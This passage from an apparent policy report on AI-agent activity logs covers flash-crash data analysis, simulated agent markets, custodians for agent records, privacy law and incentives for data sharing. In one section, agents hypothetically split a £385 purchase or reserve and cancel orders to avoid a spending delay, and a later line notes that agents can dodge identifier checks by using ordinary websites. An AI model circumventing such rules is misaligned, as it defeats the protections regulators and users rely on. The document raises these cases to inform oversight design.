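The records covered more than 15,000 accounts over four days of trading, including the day of the crash. None of the accounts had a formal label such as "market maker", so the researchers sorted them by behaviour. They looked for intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day but hold few contracts at any time. An account qualified if it had traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash and its holdings had stayed small relative to its trading, both during the day and at the end. The researchers classed the 16 most active of these accounts as High Frequency Traders and the others as Market Makers.

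Each account kept the same label on the day of the crash, whatever it did then. Otherwise, a trader that panicked and built up a large position would have dropped out of its group, and the group would have looked calmer than it was.

High Frequency Traders had accounted for about 34% of trading volume on the previous three days, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. The Market Makers' combined holdings never exceeded 1,500. Both groups traded heavily, but they could not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts.

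The researchers then estimated how each group's holdings moved with the price:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds at second t, pₜ is the price, and Δ means the change since the previous second. The β coefficients describe how the group's buying and selling is correlated with price changes in the current second and each of the previous 20. The α is a constant, φ and δ measure the influence of the group's own recent trades and holdings, and ε is whatever the equation doesn't explain. The equation is close to the kind of response rule a simulation needs.

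Kirilenko and colleagues fitted the equation to the three earlier days, then tested whether it still held during the crash. While prices were falling, the relationship changed significantly for Market Makers but not for High Frequency Traders. A simulation built from the earlier days would therefore have been roughly right about High Frequency Traders and wrong about Market Makers, and nobody could have known in advance which group it would get wrong. They also caution that the equation does not establish cause and effect, because prices and holdings influence each other.

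This analysis needed data showing which account made each trade. The public could see the price and size of each trade, and the offers waiting at the ten nearest price levels on either side, but not who was trading. An outsider could have measured the fall and the surge in volume, but could not have discovered that 16 accounts did about a third of the trading, how much each group was holding, or that one group's behaviour had changed.

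Without account data, people could also reach different conclusions about the seller. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the large fund never submitted orders that would trade immediately. Other researchers, who studied the fund's own trading, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

Even the detailed records could be interpreted in more than one way. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that High Frequency Traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. In the abstract of the published version, they say only that these traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The data also left out orders that never led to a trade, so the researchers could not see traders place offers and then withdraw them.

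WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* describes a later study, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, that used all the waiting orders, recorded to the millisecond. The researchers still lacked the specifications of the trading algorithms, and they warned that correlation was easy to mistake for causation. If an AI agent's deployer supplied its model, instructions and tools, however, researchers could rerun the agent and see how it responded to a different price.

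Another advantage of the E-mini is that it trades on only one exchange, so a single set of records covered the entire market. Kirilenko and colleagues contrast this with studies of shares that used data from NASDAQ's exchanges, which in late 2010 handled only about a third of the trading in NASDAQ-listed stocks. AI agents' purchases, emails and messages don't all go through a single exchange.

In 2012, Hayes and colleagues built a computer model of many interacting traders, calibrated it on the E-mini market and used it to study the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the model's simulated data to support how they grouped the accounts.

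### Why ordinary logs may not predict a response to change

The Market Makers changed their behaviour under conditions that did not occur on the earlier days. Logs of AI agents are similarly limited for predicting the effect of a new rule, because they don't record how agents behave under that rule.

Suppose a government is considering a ten-minute wait before any agent can spend more than £300, to prevent sudden rushes to one retailer. Today's logs may include a few deployers that already impose a delay, and their agents may make fewer bad purchases. But a deployer that adds a delay is probably cautious in other ways, and may have chosen a better model or stricter permissions. Comparing these deployers with others would count the benefits of those choices as effects of the delay.

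Agents might also respond in ways that nobody has seen, because they have had no reason to act that way before. An agent told to hurry could pay £280 for the dishwasher and £105 for delivery and installation separately, so that neither purchase triggers the wait. Another might reserve dishwashers from five retailers and cancel four of the orders ten minutes later. A simulation that takes its response rules from existing logs would include neither behaviour.

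A deployer could measure the effects of a new rule with a staged roll-out. It might apply the rule to a randomly chosen 10% of its agents in the first week and to the others later. Random selection makes the two groups similar on average, so a difference between them is likely to come from the rule. The logs still need to record the model version. If the deployer updated the model only for the agents with the new rule, nobody could separate the effect of the update from the effect of the rule. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) likewise requires recorded versions and controlled interventions before attributing a change to the model, the software around it or a learned policy.

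But this design could not measure the delay's effect on prices. All the agents shop in the same market, so if the delay slowed the rush and kept prices down, the agents without the delay would pay the lower prices too, and the comparison would show no difference. A better trial would apply the delay to whole markets, for example to dishwashers but not washing machines, or to some regions but not others. Several deployers would have to cooperate, since one company's agents might be too few to move the price.

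*BazaarBench* (2026) makes a staged change in a simulated second-hand marketplace. The researchers run 100 agents on the same model for 30 simulated days, save the state of the market, and then move 20 of the agents to a different model. All 100 keep their goods, personalities and trading histories. By returning to the saved state, the researchers can compare five models under three sets of instructions from the same starting point, in each of three markets. Each of the 45 combinations is run only once, so a small difference between two of them could be due to chance.

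Regulators cannot return a real market to a saved state, and starting a bank run as an experiment would be reckless, but accidents can sometimes substitute for experiments. If a payment service fails for an hour, researchers can compare the agents that relied on it with similar agents that used another service. To make that comparison, they need to know exactly when the failure began, which agents it affected, and what those agents were doing beforehand.

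### What simulated markets have been compared with

Researchers have built several markets populated by language-model agents, with varying amounts of real data. *Magentic Marketplace* generated all its menus, prices and requests, and tested markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included everything the customer had asked for. The customer's gain was the value of the purchase minus its price, with the value set at twice the average price of the items requested.

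The agents' choices were compared with the best ones available in this artificial market, and with those made by simpler methods such as choosing the cheapest business that had the right items. These comparisons measure how well an agent shops within the simulation. They don't show whether real customers make similar requests or real businesses offer similar choices.

One of the results would be easy to check with telemetry. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave an advantage 10 to 30 times as great as making a good offer. If real shopping agents behave this way, retailers will have much more reason to answer quickly than to cut their prices. A deployer could test this by recording when each offer arrived, what it contained, and which one the agent accepted. The log of the dishwasher purchase would therefore need to include the quotes as well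 as the payment.

*BazaarBench* uses more real-world data. The agents' starting goods and prices come from a sample of eBay listings, but a language model wrote the agents' personalities and past trades. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025) describes a simulation in which software assigns the buyers' goals and generates descriptions of the data for sale.

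*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) compares how LLMs trade with what economic theory predicts. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each have a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. Theory predicts that the price will settle at $2.00, with six trades per round. Decades of laboratory experiments have found that human traders in such markets approach the predicted price over repeated rounds. The setup is a useful test of whether models can trade sensibly, but agents in an actual shop do not all sell one identical item or follow a fixed set of rules.

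*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a market in which every agent is told that it is self-interested and has no loyalty to the others. The instructions also set how much each agent gains from each good and have it lose 20% of its stock every round. Such a simulation can show whether a rule restrains selfish agents. Whether real agents are that selfish depends partly on what deployers tell them, and the deployers hold most of those instructions.

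None of these simulations seems to use records of AI agents trading for real customers. There are still few such trades, and companies rarely publish them. Without such records, the simulations are better evidence of what could happen in a market of agents than of how often it will.

Simulated people add further errors. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared language models playing retail customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than the real ones. They also made agents look worse than they were at difficult tasks and better than they were at moderately difficult ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct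 the results.

A simulation can also be right about one outcome and wrong about another. *SimVerity* (2026) compared a simulated home with real smart lights watched by a camera. When the simulator reported success, the real lights did end up in the right state, but the simulator was consistently wrong about whether the change was already complete. Similarly, a simulation of the dishwasher market might predict average prices accurately but be useless for predicting how fast a rush develops, so researchers would have to check the two predictions separately.

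### What calibration on real customers changed

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, August 2026) examined 67 past marketing experiments at a large online retailer to measure how much real data could improve a simulation of people. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some customers a new version of a page and others the old one, and compares the results. These tests measured how many people clicked on a marketing banner.

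For each test, the researchers simulated 1,000 customers, each matched to a real participant. A general-purpose language model received the participant's profile and decided whether to click on the old banner and on the new one. The simulated customers reacted far too strongly. The average error was several times the size of the typical real effect, so predicting no effect in every test would probably have been more accurate.

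The researchers then calibrated the simulator in two steps:

1. They simulated a period before the test, when every customer saw the old banner. They already knew what the real customers had done then, so they could fit a formula that converted the simulator's predictions into realistic ones.
2. They simulated the test itself and applied the same formula to the results.

Suppose the simulator predicts that 20% of customers will click on the old banner and 26% on the new one, but only 2% actually clicked on the old one. The correction might change the predictions to 2% and 2.8%, which would reduce the predicted improvement from 6 percentage points to 0.8.

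On 16 of the experiments, calibration reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77, after the researchers allowed for random noise in the original tests. Because the error is squared, the predictions were typically about nine times closer. In a simulation of agents and their users, an improvement of that size could determine whether the model forecasts a serious bank run or an ordinary rise in withdrawals.

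The simulator's ability to tell good banners from bad ones is much more doubtful. Before calibration, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of the 67 tests. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%, and the real tests were so noisy that repeating one would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time. The simulator also tended to predict improvements, which helped its score because most of the real results were positive. Hut and Masoero found no clear evidence that it could predict the direction.

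Calibration of this kind probably would not solve that problem. In the invented example, the new banner looks better both before and after the correction, whether or not it really is. The formula came from a period when nobody had seen the new banner, so it reflected how often customers click but not how they react to a change. Researchers could use ordinary activity logs to correct a simulation of AI agents in the same way, for example by lowering the number of purchases it predicts. But to check how well it predicts the response to a spending rule, they would need the results of earlier changes to such rules.

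Hut and Masoero also warn that their simulated customers may make similar mistakes because they all run on one model. If so, 1,000 simulated customers provide less independent evidence than 1,000 people would, and the results will look more certain than they are. In a simulation of AI agents, some of that similarity would be realistic because many real agents share a model, but the researcher would need to know how many share one.

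## Who should hold the data: developers, deployers, regulators or third parties?

Simulating the dishwasher market requires knowing how many shopping agents run on each model version, but each company can count only its own. Someone has to combine figures from many companies, and could end up with a detailed record of what millions of people buy, read and write.

Who stores the records and who can see them are separate questions. Chan and colleagues suggest grading access by detail and by quantity. An outsider might see only totals, individual records with identities removed, or records that identify the user. It might be able to read every record, only the results of approved searches, or only particular records it has given a compelling reason to see. Each party should get the minimum access its legitimate purpose requires. A fraud investigator might need one user's full records, perhaps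 with an independent adjudicator's approval, while a researcher studying prices could manage with totals.

Someone might ask how many purchasing agents ran the same model version during a price spike. Suppose dishwasher prices jump at several retailers between 2 and 3 p.m., while 100,000 agents are shopping. Twenty deployers run 85,000 of these agents, and 60,000 of those use version A of one model. The other 15,000 agents run downloadable models on people's own computers. To produce the count, which contains no names, someone has to define a purchasing agent, find the records for that hour, read the model version in each, and avoid counting any agent twice.

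### Companies keep the records and open them on request

This is roughly how things work now. A regulator or researcher writes to the 20 deployers, and each decides whether to search its logs and send a figure. The model's developer could confirm which version was in use that afternoon but would struggle to tell which requests came from purchasing agents.

Suppose 14 deployers reply. Together they ran 50,000 agents, of which 36,000, or 72%, used version A. Even if the regulator knew that the other six ran 35,000 agents, version A's share of agents across all 20 deployers could be anywhere from 42% to 84%. The true figure is 71%, so the 14 replies are representative, but the regulator cannot know that.

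Companies could take weeks to reply, and some logs might expire in the meantime. They would also choose which records to share, as OpenAI did at first when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. A deployer whose agents helped cause the spike would have a reason to define "purchasing agent" narrowly.

The arrangement avoids creating new copies of people's data, and a thief would have to break into 20 companies to get all of it. It does not prevent deployers from misusing the data. Chan and colleagues list deployers, along with governments, as parties that might carry out unjustified surveillance.

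### A regulator collects the records

Deployers could instead send a regulator a short hourly record of each agent's activity. Four fields would be enough to count the agents: the time, the kind of action, the model version and a coded identifier for the agent. The regulator could use the identifiers to remove duplicates and finish the count within minutes of receiving the data.

The database would cover all 85,000 agents if the law reached all 20 deployers, though a foreign deployer might ignore the law. Deployers would have less opportunity to tailor their records, because they would have sent them before anyone asked about the spike. If a deployer's software recorded the wrong version, that error would still reach the database.

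Stein and colleagues favour an active role for governments because researchers and civil society groups often can't get companies' data, and companies have little incentive to publish it. Governments can require reports and pay for follow-up. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. A statistics office may be a better custodian of agent data than an enforcement agency, because companies would have less reason to fear being penalised for their answers.

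Stein and colleagues also warn that compulsory requests work well only if the government knows enough to ask for the right data. A promise of complete confidentiality to companies can put commercial interests in conflict with public safety.

A central list of models would help, since deployers might use different names for the same version. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential national registry of the most advanced models, which the government would oversee directly with little outsourcing. But developers would have to confirm or update their entries only twice a year, and could limit the details to the most capable models in each family. If a developer replaced one version with another, the registry might not show the change the next day, and it wouldn't count agents at all.

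Surveillance is the main objection to a regulator's database. Chan and colleagues observe that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because so much of their activity passes through deployers. A regulator that collected records from every deployer would see more than any one of them, and a single break-in could expose all of it. The four fields reveal little about one purchase, but an identifier that stayed the same for a year would link the purchase of a dishwasher to that of a pregnancy test and to a political donation, if the recorded kinds of action were specific enough.

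### An independent body holds the records

A data trust is an organisation that manages data on behalf of the people it concerns. Chan and colleagues suggest considering trusts, or more decentralised schemes, in which users or their accountable representatives decide who may use the data. Under a trust, a researcher would submit the question about the price spike and explain why they were asking. The trustees would check the purpose, an analyst would run the search, and the trust would release the total.

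Approval could take longer than the search, so the trustees could approve the question in advance and have the software count agents whenever prices rose by more than 10% in an hour.

A data trust's coverage depends on whether participation is compulsory. With records of a random 10% of the deployers' agents, or 8,500 agents, the trust could normally estimate version A's share to within about one percentage point. But volunteers are not a random sample. If many of them preferred a privacy-conscious deployer that used version B, the error could be much larger, and more volunteers of the same kind would not fix it.

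The trust separates the people who want to use the data from those who decide whether they can. It doesn't remove the danger of keeping so much data in one place, and a government could pass a law to obtain it. Funding is another difficulty. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent bodies need funding and access. A trust that depended on the largest deployers for its budget might hesitate to publish figures that embarrassed them.

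In their draft on auditing agents, Kühlewind and Birkholz describe another kind of independent custodian, an "Audit Store" that is separate from the agent it records. A deployer can use independent logging, attestation, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence has to be. One company may also perform several of the roles, although they acknowledge that this makes collusion easier.

The store is meant to reconstruct individual tasks, so it might not hold the data needed to answer the question about the spike. The draft's example records identify the agent, the user and the permission, but have no field for the model version. An analyst could use the store to count purchasing agents, but could group them by version only if it also held attestation evidence or a conversation record that named the model.

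### The records stay put and approved questions go to them

Chan and colleagues include approved queries among their grades of access, and totals among the levels of detail. Combining the two makes it possible to count agents without collecting their records:

1. A coordinating body writes the question as a small program, with exact definitions of the hour and of a purchasing agent.
2. A review panel approves the program.
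3. Each deployer runs it on its own logs.
4. Each deployer returns a count for every model version, and nothing else.
5. The coordinating body adds up the counts.

The body does not even need to see each company's count to learn the total. Suppose three deployers have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 agents on version A. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, then the first deployer in the pair adds it to its count and the other subtracts it. If the first and second agree on 700, the first and third on 400, and the second and third on 900, they report 6,100, 3,200 and 700. The reports still add up to 10,000 because the random numbers cancel out.

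A total can reveal something about one person, especially if someone compares two totals that differ by a single user. Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy as a protection. A method is differentially private at level ε if adding or removing one user's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1.

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise whose typical size is √2 × k/ε, where k is the largest number of agents that one user can add to the count. If each user has one agent and ε is 0.1, the noise is about 14 agents, which hardly matters in a total of 60,000. If a user can have a shopping agent and five copies of it, k is 6 and the noise rises to about 85. That is still small compared with the total, but it is more than four times a count of 20 agents on a rare version.

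Every further question weakens the guarantee. By the simplest calculation, a hundred questions at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10, which raises the factor to about 22,000 and leaves almost no protection. Someone therefore has to ration the questions, and researchers may disagree about whose should be answered.

The larger problem is that each deployer runs the program on records it could have edited, and the random numbers would hide a suspicious count from the coordinating body. An outside party that already held hashes of the logs could visit a few deployers chosen at random and check that they had used the original records. Duplicates are also hard to remove. If a shopping agent at one deployer delegates its purchase to an agent at another, both may appear in the total. The program could count only agents that received their instructions directly from a user, if the logs showed where each instruction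 came from.

The program, like a real-time monitor that keeps no logs, counts only what someone already knew to look for. Researchers would still have to read some individual records to find out which questions to ask.

| | Companies open records on request | Regulator's database | Independent body | Approved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that choose to reply | Deployers within the law's reach | Participants, unless the law compels everyone | Deployers that connect their logs |
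| Speed | Weeks | Minutes, once data arrive | Minutes with advance approval; otherwise perhaps months | Minutes with software in place; otherwise weeks |
| Integrity | The company selects the records | Later edits are detectable; false entries remain | As for a regulator | The company could alter its logs first, unless outsiders hold hashes |
| Privacy | No new copies | Officials could follow individuals | Depends on the trustees and on what a government can compel | Only totals leave the company |
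| Security | Many separate targets | One very valuable target | One very valuable target | Many targets, plus the query system |
| Conflict of interest | The company under scrutiny writes the answer | The government may want the data for other purposes | Funders may have influence | The company runs a program that others wrote |

For the price spike, approved questions look like the best choice if the law requires deployers to answer and an outside party holds the hashes. For investigating one serious failure, an independent copy of the complete records would be much better. The two tasks don't need the same custodian, so a single large database of everything agents do would be hard to justify.

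### What happened with stocks, swaps and social media

The closest precedent for a regulator's database is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a record of orders and trades in US stocks and options. After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators took nearly five months to publish their full account of it. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to build a system that would let regulators follow an order from one company to the next. Exchanges and brokers report each order, change, cancellation and trade, generally by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.

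The first contractor lost the job in 2019, and brokers did not start reporting until 2020. By 2025 the system's annual budget was about $250 million, not counting what brokers spent on their own reporting. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass their share of the cost to brokers, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025.

Investors also sued in 2024, arguing that collecting their data was an unconstitutional search. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth. The database still uses a code to connect each customer's trades, and regulators can ask the broker for the name. Agent records could work the same way, with the deployer keeping the user's identity.

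Regulators could use the CAT to answer a question like the one about the price spike quite well, but a day late. The CAT also leaves out futures, so it would not contain the E-mini trades that played a large part in the flash crash. A database of shopping agents' purchases might similarly omit the pricing agents whose changes had prompted those purchases.

Swap data repositories are closer to the independent body, although private companies run them as businesses. A swap is a contract to exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies to report their swaps to a repository and gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) access to most of the data. Reporting began at the end of 2012.

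The early data were poor because companies filled in the fields differently. In March 2013, CFTC Commissioner Scott O'Malia said that staff could not find the "London Whale" trades in the files, even though JPMorgan had lost more than $6 billion on them the year before. The CFTC adopted more uniform fields in 2020 and required companies to use them from December 2022, ten years after reporting began. An agent database could easily have the same problem if it started collecting data before deployers agreed on how to record a model version.

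The repositories also disputed who should hold the data. CME, which runs both a clearing house and a repository, wanted to send the swaps it cleared to its own repository. When the CFTC approved this in 2013, DTCC, which ran a rival repository, sued. If several repositories hold the data, a regulator may need to combine their records to see the whole market.

The Dodd-Frank Act originally let foreign regulators see the data only if they promised to cover the legal costs of any lawsuit that resulted from their use of it. Many said they could not promise this, and Congress removed the condition in 2015. The reporting companies bear the running costs by paying the repositories' fees and maintaining their own reporting software, so the system has no single budget comparable to the CAT's.

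Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act leaves the records with the companies. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants internal data applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland. The regulator checks the researcher's independence, funding and data security, and whether the project concerns a systemic risk in the EU. It can then order the platform to provide the data. The platform may ask the regulator to change the order if it doesn't have the data, or if access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness.

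The act became law in 2022, but the detailed rules for this procedure took effect only on 29 October 2025, so there was little experience with it by the end of that year. Regulators have to pay for the vetting, and platforms have to prepare the data.

Article 40 also entitles qualifying researchers to data that are already public on a platform. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers. A right of access evidently has little effect unless a regulator enforces it.

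A similar procedure for agents would suit a study of last year's price spikes, since a few months' delay would not matter. The 45-million-user threshold would fit poorly, because it would exempt twenty deployers with five million users each, even though together they could move a market.

### Agents without a deployer

None of the four arrangements would automatically cover the 15,000 agents on people's own computers, because those agents have no deployer to keep or send their records. How much this matters for the price spike depends on whether version A is downloadable. If it isn't, none of the 15,000 can be using it, and its share is 60% of all purchasing agents, not the 71% calculated from the deployers' records. If it is downloadable, nobody would know where between 60% and 75% its share fell.

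Some agents have several deployers, each running only part of the system. Chan and colleagues note that a user might build an agent from different companies' systems, none of which seems important enough on its own to justify detailed monitoring. One company might provide the model that plans a purchase and another the model that reads web pages, and neither would see the whole task.

When people run open models on rented servers, the compute provider can see who holds the account, how much hardware the customer uses and when, and how much data moves in and out. It could notice that a customer's hardware use tripled during the price spike. It usually would not know which model was running, or whether the customer was buying dishwashers or translating novels. Finding out would probably require inspecting the customer's software or data, which many businesses would refuse to allow.

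Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could ask customers with large deployments for proof that they identify and monitor their agents. This would give the providers a lot of power, because a handful of companies dominate the market and monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. A provider with weak security could also leak the information it collected.

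A tool provider such as the retailer sees the order but usually can't tell which model placed it, or even that the visitor is an agent. Retailers could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer, but an agent can avoid the check by using the ordinary website as a person would. Tests that distinguish people from software would have to keep improving as agents do. Asking for proof of identity would create a new privacy problem and might not work, because an agent could present a forged or stolen document.

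Requiring identifiers everywhere would also push people towards the approved deployers. Chan and colleagues warn that these deployers might log far too much, either under government pressure or because they had gained influence over the regulator. The deployers' agents might also serve some people badly, such as speakers of languages with little digital text. If most people used the same few deployers, one faulty update would affect more people.

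To reduce these risks, Chan and colleagues would start with voluntary standards. Open-source software could let people add identifiers to agents they run themselves, and an independent organisation could certify the identifiers. They cite Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates for secure websites. A government could also make identifiers compulsory only for business users or for dangerous tools, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens. Alternatively, it could have courts count compliance in the user's favour when they decide liability for harm. An appliance retailer is unlikely to be classed as a dangerous tool, so the number of privately run shopping agents would probably remain an estimate.

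### What privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person, which would include most shopping agents' logs. Under Article 5, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose or keep them in identifiable form for longer than necessary. A deployer that logs emails to detect attacks therefore can't simply pass those emails to someone who studies prices. Article 5 is more lenient towards statistics and scientific research with suitable safeguards, which is a legal advantage of answering approved questions with totals only.

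Other parts of the regulation encourage logging. Article 32 requires appropriate security, which is hard to achieve without some record of what an agent did. Detailed monitoring helps protect an agent but also increases the amount of regulated personal data, a tension that the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) calls the "Telemetry Paradox" in comments to NIST on AI agent security. ICLE approaches law through economic costs and incentives, and in these comments it favours technical standards over prescriptive mandates.

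One of its examples is a hospital whose agent processes insurance claims. To detect malicious instructions and billing errors, the hospital needs records of the agent's tool calls and reasoning. Those records may contain patients' medical details, which US health-privacy law requires the hospital to keep to a minimum. A software company that serves many customers may need to compare sessions across all of them to notice an intruder, but each customer's contract may set a different date for deleting the same log.

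ICLE says European regulators accept network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but expect organisations to document why the processing is necessary and how it affects the people concerned. A deployer still can't be sure in advance which logs a regulator will accept. If the deployer's software records tool calls on the user's device, the ePrivacy Directive may also require the user's consent unless the recording is strictly necessary.

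According to ICLE, companies respond to this uncertainty by recording too little, because a privacy violation can lead to an identifiable lawsuit while the harm from a missing log is diffuse. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. ICLE cites a study that found the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store, and a mathematical model of how much companies should spend on security. Neither measures what deployers of agents record. The version of the model ICLE cites limits sensible spending to 37% of the expected loss, but that limit doesn't show how much spending falls when the law is unclear.

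ICLE would keep some restrictions, such as rules that stop employers from reusing security logs to judge their staff. It considers a restriction wasteful when the data mainly serve to detect breaches, reveal less than the content would, and cannot be used for other purposes. It asks NIST to classify telemetry by sensitivity and publish sample rules for how long to keep each type and who may see it. The model version and the time of a purchase would probably count as less sensitive than a mailbox. But an exemption for security data might not help someone who counts agents during a price spike, because they are studying a market.

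US communications law is poorly suited to agents for a different reason. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 distinguishes between intercepting a message in transit and accessing one in storage. An agent's software continuously copies, processes and stores messages, so the distinction is hard to apply. ICLE adds that the details of a tool call might be the content of a communication under one provision and ordinary system data under another. If an agent reads an email from the user's friend, that friend may have more at stake than the user or the deployer.

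The Stored Communications Act, the part of the 1986 law that covers stored messages, could also affect who may hold the records. It generally lets a covered company give customer records that contain no message content to a private organisation, but the company may give them to the government only with legal process, with consent or in an emergency. If the act covered a deployer, the deployer might find it easier to give records to a data trust than to a regulator, unless Congress passed a new law. It is unclear how a shopping agent's deployer would be classified under the act.

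The FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and it ordered the alcohol-delivery company Drizly to collect less data and delete what it no longer needed. ICLE concludes that a company can get into trouble both for monitoring too little and for keeping too much data.

A data trust would have legal duties of its own. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* summarises the British regulator's view that an organisation's responsibility for personal data depends on what it does, regardless of its contracts. The ICO was writing about advertising, but the same reasoning would probably make a trust responsible if it decided which questions to answer. A contractor that only stored encrypted copies on the deployers' instructions would have a smaller role.

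The EU may also change its rules on coded data, which would affect any scheme that replaces users' names with identifiers. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position that would clarify when a person is still identifiable after their name is replaced, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The European Parliament had not adopted its own position when the summary was published in late November, so negotiations could not begin.

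That month the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on privacy-protective agentic AI at its meeting in Brussels, and the ICO was among the sponsors, as Malcolm reports. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner helped to draft it. HK01's *私隱公署打擊「起底」奪全球執法大獎 牽頭草擬代理式AI私隱決議* (2026) reports that the resolution urges organisations to consider privacy risks when they design or use agents, and encourages developers to look for innovative solutions. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind companies, and advice this general would not settle how long a deployer should keep a log or who else may hold a copy.

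Regulators with legal powers may settle those points case by case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about agents and the training of related models. The DPC is the lead GDPR authority for those companies across the EU, so its decision about one deployer's logs could affect users in every member state.

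## Why would companies share the data?

Regulators can compel companies to hand over some records, but companies still decide what to log, how long to keep it and how hard to look for problems. How willing they are to share depends largely on what they expect to gain or lose, which differs among developers, deployers and tool providers.

| | Developer | Deployer | Tool provider |
|---|---|---|---|
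| **Costs** | | | |
| Liability | Records may show when staff learned of a fault in the model | Logs may show that the agent exceeded the user's instructions | Records may expose a security hole or a mishandled order |
| Trade secrets | The model's reasoning, training methods, safeguards | Prompts, scaffolding, choice of tools | Margins, stock levels, fraud checks |
| Customers' confidentiality | Business customers' requests | Users' emails, purchases and instructions | Orders and account details |
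| Reputation | One incident may put people off every product that uses the model | Users can switch to another agent | Customers may blame the shop for an agent's mistake |
| Engineering | Matching separate requests to one session | Common fields, redaction, longer storage | Recognising agents, storing their trace IDs |
| **Gains** | | | |
| Warnings | How the model fails in real use | Hostile web pages and faults that other deployers have met | Agents that have caused trouble elsewhere |
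| Access | Sales to deployers that insist on records | Entry to shops and banks that insist on records | Custom from agents whose deployers want records of orders |
| Insurance and legal risk | Evidence of careful testing | Evidence that the user approved a purchase | Evidence of what the agent ordered |
| Trust | From deployers and governments | From users | From shoppers and banks |

Suppose the shopping agent's deployer discovers that its agent has been assuming that "delivery" includes installation, and that 300 customers have been left with uninstalled dishwashers. A warning would let other deployers fix the same fault, but the 300 customers and any lawyers they hire would also learn from it what the company knew. The deployer would therefore take on nearly all the risk of a warning that mostly benefits its rivals. A retailer that shared its order records would risk less, since it doesn't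 hold customers' email, but it has little reason to pay for the engineering while agents bring it few customers.

Cheaper insurance is still a speculative benefit of sharing data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident reports, and Hoefer expects the reports to help insurers learn which controls work. Neither estimates the saving, and a company with a poor record might pay a higher premium.

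### An illustration: ten firms and a shared pool

Suppose ten firms could each contribute data to a common pool. A firm that contributes loses 5 units of value through engineering work, legal advice and lost secrets. Its data are worth 1 unit to each of the ten firms. The contributor itself benefits because putting its records into a common form helps it find its own faults.

If all ten firms share, each receives 10 units of value and gives up 5, so it ends up with 5, compared with 0 if nobody shares. But a firm that shares gives up 5 units and gets back only 1 of the 10 it creates, so it would be 4 units better off not sharing, whatever the others do.

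| Other firms that share | Result if this firm shares | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |

If every firm reasons this way, the pool stays empty.

A fine for withholding data or a reward for sharing it makes sharing the better choice if it is larger than 4. If a firm's nine rivals all share, a fine of 4.5 leaves the firm with 5 if it shares and 4.5 if it doesn't. A reward of 4.5 gives it 9.5 if it shares and 9 if it doesn't. When all ten firms share, nobody pays a fine, but someone has to fund rewards totalling 45.

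*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, would have developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting framework and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. A deposit of 4.5 would work like the fine, except that nobody would have to collect the money afterwards. However, a firm could avoid paying the deposit by not joining.

Another option is to let only contributors see the pool. A firm that holds back then gets 0, so if the other nine share, it gives up 9 to save 4. But sharing leaves a firm better off only if at least five others also share; with only three others, it would end up with −1. A new pool might therefore fail for lack of members even though every firm would gain from a full one, and a government or a large customer might have to bring in the first six firms together.

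The game leaves out several things that make sharing harder:

- **Rivalry.** If each of the nine rivals can use a firm's data to take business worth 0.5 from it, the saving from holding back rises to 8.5, and a fine of 4.5 is no longer enough.
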